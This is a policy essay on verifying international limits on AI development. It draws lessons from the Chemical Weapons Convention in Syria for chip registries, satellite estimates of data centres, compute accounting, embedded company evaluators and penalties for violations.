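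In September Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord includes outside reviews but creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). A company that gave its auditors an incomplete list of models would break a promise but face no penalty under the accord.

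### Registering chips and declaring training runs

Some proposed international agreements would make states account for the hardware as well as the models. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation in California, published a draft treaty called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's notification threshold. Developers could carry out runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations if they declared them and accepted monitoring.

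States would also have to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and bring it into a facility that inspectors could monitor. The threshold is far below the size of the largest data centres, which hold hundreds of thousands of chips, because much smaller clusters could still reach 10²⁴ operations. At 40 per cent of their top speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to do so, and 160 would need six months.

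The draft comes much closer than the laws in force to testing whether a declaration is complete. It would require a full inventory of large clusters and allow challenge inspections of suspected sites. But a state would still supply much of the first inventory, and the starting figure was the weak point in Syria's case. If a country with a million H100s hid 2 per cent of them, those 20,000 chips could finish a banned training run in about 35 hours. Foreign intelligence could not have spotted a 2 per cent gap in Syria's chemicals, and counting chips to within 2 per cent would be hard too.

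One big advantage of AI chips over chemicals is that very few companies can make the most advanced ones, and those companies know how many they have sold. A registry that began with the manufacturers' figures would not depend on the buyer's honesty, just as inspectors in Iraq could use suppliers' records of growth medium sales. Sales records would be less useful for chips that had been resold several times or smuggled across a border before the registry began.

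What states must declare determines what inspectors can check. If states declare only training runs, inspectors can check whether each declared run was as large as the state said, but they have no second record to show whether the list is complete. If states also declare every large data centre, inspectors can ask for an explanation when one is busy but has no declared work. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) considers how to detect both unauthorised training runs and unauthorised data centres, and argues for preparing verification methods before governments urgently need them. Some of these methods, such as satellite images and chips that report their location, do not rely on a state's declaration.

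### Evaluators inside the companies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed putting outsiders inside AI companies. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models and their risks, but Amodei acknowledged in a September 2026 essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Readers therefore cannot tell what even an accurate report leaves out.

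*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes embedded evaluators and calls them the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. The evaluators would have permanent access like an employee's. They would check whether the company followed its own safety rules, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. The precedent is banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

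Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other companies. In October it agreed to an assessment by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The following month, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, proposes writing five elements into law: embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and auditing, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a way to pace progress at the frontier. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) explains what some of these would mean. Companies would have to assess every frontier model when they started training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine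 the models, and the government could block a training run as well as a release.

Under those rules, a company could not avoid declaring a model by using it only internally. An evaluator with an employee's access could look at the schedule for the company's chips, ask engineers what they were working on and notice a training run that the company had not reported. The OPCW's Declaration Assessment Team never had comparable access in Syria, where it had to interview witnesses in front of Syrian officials.

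Under the speed limit, Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. Customers can't tell whether engineers started on the third day, but an evaluator with access to the internal usage logs can. Similarly, according to Parekh, OpenAI disclosed in November that it had paused training its most capable models in September. OpenAI's essay on controlling AI proposed no enforcement and no role for government.

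Evaluators can lose their independence, particularly if the company they evaluate chooses them, pays them and can ask them to leave. To address this, Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 would require at least one evaluator without financial ties to the developer, and a system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from shopping for a lenient one, as The Decoder reports. Anthropic concedes that transparency alone is "not sufficient for advanced AI" (Anthropic, 2026). Companies can still withdraw evaluators' access until a law requires them to provide it.

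Amodei would also keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with every AI law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, though he considers Anthropic's idea of good safety practice badly inadequate. The prospect of a large damages claim may give a company more reason to be honest than a $1 million fine for a missing report. Liability would do little about the risk of a catastrophe that left nobody alive to sue.

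Embedded evaluators could make one company's account much more complete, but they would learn nothing about a secret project in a country that had not let them in. The last step of Amodei's September plan is to coordinate with authoritarian governments, and he acknowledges that verifying their compliance would be a serious challenge.

### The Convention as a model for AI

Writers on AI governance cite the Chemical Weapons Convention, some with more confidence than Syria's record supports. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) uses the OPCW as a case study and carefully describes it as overseeing the destruction of stockpiles and production facilities "declared by member states". The paper also cites the agency's work on safe chemistry, training and shared good practice, which gives states a reason to belong other than fear of being caught.

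*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further and takes the Convention as a model for controlling AI computing. It says this approach works even where harmful uses look much like legitimate ones and "production activities can be easily concealed". The first half of the comparison is good, because a data centre can train a dangerous model or answer customers' questions, just as a chemical plant can make pesticides or precursors for sarin. The Convention deals with this overlap by combining declarations with inspections.

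The claim about concealment is much weaker, since Syria and Libya both hid weapons from the OPCW until their governments fell.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* also says that chemical weapons, unlike their ingredients, have no civilian use. Chlorine is an exception, and the Convention covers it only through the general purpose criterion. A threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations is more like the Convention's Schedules, which list specific chemicals. It is easier to apply than a test of purpose, but a developer could declare every model above the threshold and still have a dangerous one below it.

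## Checking for undeclared AI computing and training

The OPCW's only list of Syria's chemical weapons was the one Syria wrote. The OPCW also lacked safe access to suspected sites and private interviews with witnesses, and Russia vetoed the penalties. An agreement to limit AI development could fail in all of these ways. Its inspectors would start with a better count of advanced AI chips, because so few companies make them. But they would have much less evidence to examine after a breach, since a secret training run leaves no victims or contaminated soil.

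*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the checking into two tasks, which match the correctness and completeness of a declaration. Inspectors would have to verify that declared computing was what its owner reported, and that nobody was doing large-scale computing outside the declaration. The paper defines "large-scale" as thousands of AI chips running for months. Undeclared work could take place in data centres that inspectors know about or in ones they don't. The system is only about as good as its weakest check, because a government that wants to cheat will try to get past that one.

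### Counting chips from the factory

Making an advanced AI chip takes parts and machines that very few companies can supply. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors. Three companies make the high-speed memory that goes beside them, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. China is expanding its own memory production, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, expects memory to hold back Huawei, China's biggest AI chip developer, until about 2028. An inspector who knows how much memory a chip maker received can work out the maximum number of chips it could have made.

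*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker 2023) describes how inspectors could count a chip factory's output. Instruments on the machines would record production, monitors at the gates would check what left the site, and auditors would compare the factory's purchases of materials with the number of chips it reported. UN inspectors made a similar comparison using Iraq's purchases of growth medium.

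*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Inspectors would locate the chips once, at the factory or in an initial inventory, and then monitor them. One reason to count chips rather than buildings is that a single training run can increasingly use several data centres.

Outsiders have already traced most of the world's AI chips to an owner. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI's estimates assign 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to specific companies. Much of the rest is probably traceable too, which would leave around a million with no known owner. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives Epoch AI's total in H100-equivalents, a unit of computing power. One newer chip can count as two or more H100s, so there are probably fewer physical chips.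 According to Epoch AI, five American companies own over 70 per cent of the total.

Epoch AI worked from company earnings, analysts' estimates and press reports, with no power to inspect. An agency that could read the makers' order books should do considerably better.

### A balance for five million chips

Suppose a country has bought 5 million chips, all of them H100s. Google alone owns about that much computing power. Inspectors compare the makers' sales records with what they can find:

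| | Chips |
|---|---|
| Makers' records of deliveries to the country | 5,000,000 |
| Inspectors' count in declared data centres | 4,700,000 |
| Chips that records confirm as scrapped or re-exported | 200,000 |
| Unexplained | 100,000 |

The 2 per cent gap may well have an innocent explanation. In the third quarter of 2026 the American company Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the AI chips it makes for Google, or nearly 9,000 a day, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At that rate, if the buyer recorded chips 12 days after the seller did, their records would differ by more than 100,000 chips. Chips can also sit unused for weeks or months after delivery.

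However, 100,000 chips are enough for a very large training run. At 40 per cent of their top speed, they would need roughly this long:

| Training run | Operations | Time on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Limit in the draft superintelligence treaty | 10²⁴ | 7 hours |
| EU notification threshold | 10²⁵ | 3 days |
| Threshold in California and New York | 10²⁶ | 29 days |
| Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI | 5 × 10²⁶ | 145 days |
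| Five times Grok 4 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 2 years |

A summary of findings by Epoch AI listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run and estimated that frontier training grows roughly fivefold a year. The last row therefore shows where the trend would lead a year after Grok 4. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) notes that the real figures for the newest models are uncertain because developers often keep them secret. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) implies a top speed about twice as high for 8-bit arithmetic, a less precise kind of calculation. A developer who could train that way would need about half the time shown.

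A 2 per cent error would let a country secretly cross every legal threshold now in force within a month, though it probably would not let the country match the leading developers, who have far more chips. To rule out a run of 10²⁶ operations over a whole year, inspectors would have to account for all but about 8,000 (0.16 per cent) of the 5 million chips. For the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴, they could miss only about 80.

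Serial numbers make this less hopeless than it sounds. If the makers register every chip, inspectors can pick numbers at random and ask the owner to produce those chips. Baker gives a formula for how many they need to check:

number of checks = ln(1 − *p*) ÷ ln(1 − *M*/*N*)

Here *p* is the chance of catching a violation, *M* is the number of missing chips and *N* is the number on the register. Inspectors would need 114 checks for a 90 per cent chance of noticing that 100,000 of 5 million chips are missing. They would need about 1,440 checks if 8,000 chips were missing, and about 144,000 if 80 were missing.

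If a register lists chips from the factory onward, inspectors can check whether its entries are correct instead of whether an owner has declared every chip, because an owner who hides a listed chip still has to explain where it is. The OPCW could never do this in Syria, because nobody outside the programme had numbered the bombs. But random checks can't find a chip that was never on the register, such as one its maker sold before the register began.

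### Estimating a data centre from orbit

Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is the site of one of China's largest AI data centres. Epoch AI's researchers estimated its capacity without entering it. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, describe how they did so:

1. They bought high-resolution satellite images and counted the cooling units on and around the buildings. The type and size of each unit show roughly how much heat it can remove, and so how much power the computers inside can draw.
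2. They left out one zone of the campus. Its buildings look almost identical to the others but have far fewer cooling towers, so they are unlikely to hold powerful AI chips.
3. They looked for signs of operation. One image shows what looks like water vapour above a cooling tower, and in another the fans have coloured "ghosts" because they were turning.
4. They matched the date when each building started up to Huawei's estimated chip sales, allowing four months between sale and use.

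The four finished buildings could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment, and three of them were running. Cottier and Bye concluded that the three held about 113,000 Huawei chips, equal to about 81,000 H100s. That is 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX data centre in Tennessee that they rank as the world's largest.

A government could not plausibly leave a site like this out of its declaration. The biggest data centres are even more conspicuous. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists three that can draw between about 820 and 1,040 megawatts, while the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Syria's chemical stores had no comparable signature, and nobody could have estimated their contents by looking at their roofs.

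The estimate for Horinger is uncertain, though, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. That spread of 105,000 for one well-photographed site is as large as the whole gap in the chip balance. The calculation also relies on a reported figure for how full the district's server racks are, about 76 per cent, which outsiders can't determine from photographs.

Estimates for a whole country are even less precise. ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A range that wide could expose a declaration that was far too low, but not a small undeclared reserve. The 2013 estimates of Syria's stockpile had the same limitation.

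The images also don't show who is using the chips or what for. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes another large site in Inner Mongolia, with an estimated 123,000 H100-equivalents, and says only that the chips are "possibly" ByteDance's.

Satellites also become less useful as sites get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten judge them reliable above about 10 megawatts, enough to power 10,000 H100 chips. In one test, an automated classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single piece of open research, and intelligence agencies may do better. Utility records of power use have similar limits, since other industries also draw steady loads and the power company has to cooperate.

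A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325. That is probably an undercount, but an inspectorate could visit that many sites. According to Baker, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, carries out about 2,900 inspections a year.

Public searches have so far located only a minority of the world's AI computing. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had found the sites of 15 per cent of it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated that its list of more than 500 systems covered 10 to 20 per cent. These projects looked mainly for large systems in public sources, so the rest is not necessarily hidden. But Baker and colleagues are right to treat satellite images as a supplement to other checks.

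### Access to sites that nobody declared

In 2007 Israel bombed a building in eastern Syria that housed an undeclared nuclear reactor. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) learned about the reactor from Western intelligence agencies after the bombing. It had the authority to demand a special inspection but did not do so.

Baker traces this to the IAEA's older agreements, which concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to reveal undeclared ones. The IAEA could request a special inspection elsewhere, but governments expected it to have credible evidence of a violation first. After inspectors missed much of Iraq's nuclear programme, states negotiated an Additional Protocol that made visits to suspect sites more routine. Baker found no known major failure under the stronger system, although an undiscovered failure would not be on record.

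The same change would help an AI agreement. If the inspectorate could visit a few suspected sites every year on its own authority, a visit would not amount to an accusation, and no government would have to take the diplomatic step of demanding a visit.

Scher and Thiergart think inspections of data centres could begin immediately, because they need no new technology. Inspectors would count the chips, install cameras and return to check that none had been removed. A hall full of AI chips is also harder to clear than a warehouse, because the power supply and cooling plant stay behind. The five days' warning that a suspected state can get under the Convention would therefore matter less.

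Companies would worry more about theft, because someone who copied a company's model would have the product itself, while an inspector near a chemical store might learn a recipe. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a comparable risk when they told each other where their nuclear missiles were. An inspector can also count chips without seeing what they are calculating.

### Records of what the chips did

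Even after finding every chip, inspectors need a second balance, which researchers call compute accounting, to check that the owners have declared all the work their chips do. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days, a total of 7.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors can confirm declared jobs that used 6.9 million, the other 300,000 would allow a run of about 4 × 10²³ operations, less than half the draft treaty's limit.

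Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to confirm the jobs:

- **Security features in the chips.** The chips would keep signed logs of their activity for inspectors to analyse. This could give the clearest view, but some existing chips may not be secure enough and would need replacing.
- **Network taps.** Separate devices that both sides had vetted would record the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work. Some versions could fit existing data centres.
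- **Power meters and other sensors.** These would measure how hard the chips were working. Inspectors would also repeat parts of a declared job on trusted computers to see whether they got the same result.

Chips could also report their location. Scher and Thiergart explain that a chip can exchange signals with servers in known places, and the response times show roughly where it is. The method works only if the chip can prove its identity, and the safeguards for this on existing chips may not be strong enough against a determined government.

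None of this is ready for use between rival states. Baker and colleagues found in early 2025 that most of the technical problems on their list were getting little or no attention. They identified dedicated funding of $4.1 million in 2024 and a further $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025, far less than governments have given or promised for the OPCW's Syrian missions. The UK AI Security Institute has, however, tried out confidential testing with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software.

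### Informants and interviews

The remaining three layers that Baker and colleagues propose rely on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews, and national intelligence agencies. They need little new technology and can address every kind of violation, including ones that no instrument was set up to detect.

A large AI project involves many people who might reveal it. The draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, mentions researchers, data centre operators, hardware sellers and the technicians who install the cooling. It also argues that states would sign such an agreement only if fear of AI were widespread, so some of the staff would share that fear. This is plausible for a company in an open society, but much less so for a military project with a small, carefully chosen staff and severe punishments for disclosure.

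Staff would need more protection than witnesses had in Syria, where government officials sat in on the interviews. They would need a confidential way to reach the international inspectorate and a safe place to live afterwards. Interviewers should meet them, preferably abroad, with no one from their own government present.

Intelligence agencies have the best record of finding undeclared sites. Baker examined the four countries where the IAEA had investigated secret nuclear facilities. The IAEA learned of those in Syria, North Korea and Iran mainly from intelligence tips. In Iraq, it had special powers from the Security Council.

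Intelligence is of little use to inspectors if governments do not share it, and the United States reportedly never told the OPCW which chemical sites in Syria it suspected. Tips can also be wrong, as in Iraq in 2003, so the inspectorate should treat each one as a reason to investigate. It can start by checking paperwork. When the IAEA asked Syria about certain materials, Syria said they were for hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed their purpose as acid filtration.

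### Training without a crime scene

Investigators at Ltamenah had bomb fragments, soil and injured people to examine, whereas a training run produces a file of numbers and uses a lot of electricity. Inspectors may have no incident to investigate unless someone uses the finished model in a way that outsiders notice. Baker and colleagues point out that the economic or military effects of a forbidden model might not be visible until it had done harm or given its owner an unfair advantage. Even then, it could be hard to tell whether a sudden scientific advance came from a secret model, a permitted one or ordinary research.

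This is the most serious difference from the Syrian case, where each sarin attack gave investigators new evidence. With AI, inspectors would have to rely almost entirely on what they could learn about chips, power and people before anything went wrong.

Inspectors might sometimes have a model to examine, for example after a cyberattack. Baker and colleagues propose that developers declare their models, training data and code through systems designed to keep them secret. A confidential archive of these could in principle serve the same purpose as the OPCW's samples of Syria's sarin ingredients, by showing whether a misused model came from a declared one. It would not identify who had trained a model that matched nothing in the archive.

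A finished model is also much harder to eliminate than a stock of chemicals. Once the *Cape Ray* had neutralised Syria's mustard agent, that agent was gone. A model is software, so its owner can copy it freely. Destroying the chips that trained it leaves the copies intact, and inspectors who watch someone delete one copy cannot know that it was the last.

AI chips resemble chlorine more than sarin because they have many ordinary uses. Epoch AI estimates that the best-resourced AI developers together use probably less than half of the world's AI computing. Much of the rest serves ordinary purposes, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see. An unreported hall of chips might belong to a company that was late with its forms, and inspectors would need records of the chips' work or a witness to find out.

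The number of chips inspectors must find also shrinks as training becomes more efficient, whereas the lethal dose of sarin stays the same. If the number needed for a given ability fell by two thirds every year, a rate chosen only for illustration, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 in two years and 3,700 in three. By then, the data centre would be too small for satellites to detect reliably.

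For this reason, Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could keep a particular AI ability out of reach indefinitely. They think verifiers could monitor the most advanced models, which need the most chips, and so give governments time to prepare defences before others catch up. This aim is more modest than the Convention's ban on chemical weapons, but chip counts and satellite images could support it.

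### Penalties without a veto

Koopmanschap and Barten don't analyze how to respond to a violation. Baker and colleagues briefly describe a series of steps for ambiguous findings. Inspectors could ask for an explanation, investigate more closely, demand tighter monitoring, require a cluster of chips to stop for a while, and then impose partial penalties. In Syria, the OPCW got little further than the first two steps in ten years.

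A timetable would make stalling harder. For example, the agreement could give a country 60 days to account for an unexplained gap, after which closer monitoring would begin unless three quarters of the members voted to stop it. The Chemical Weapons Convention already uses this kind of rule for challenge inspections.

Inspectors would also have to decide whether a company broke the rules without its government's knowledge or with its help. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments and the owners of data centres to report violations on their territory or equipment. If a government promptly reports a company, the company is probably at fault, but a government that stays silent about a violation it should have noticed is probably complicit.

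Cutting off the supply of new chips would be the most useful penalty. The few countries where the essential suppliers are based could do this together without asking the Security Council, and it would soon affect a country that wanted to stay near the frontier. But it would work poorly against the countries that matter most. The United States has the largest owners of AI chips and several of the companies that design them, so it could resist a cut-off and help block one against a friendly country. China makes some of its own chips, though fewer and weaker ones. Even a complete cut-off would leave a country with the chips it had and the models it had already trained.
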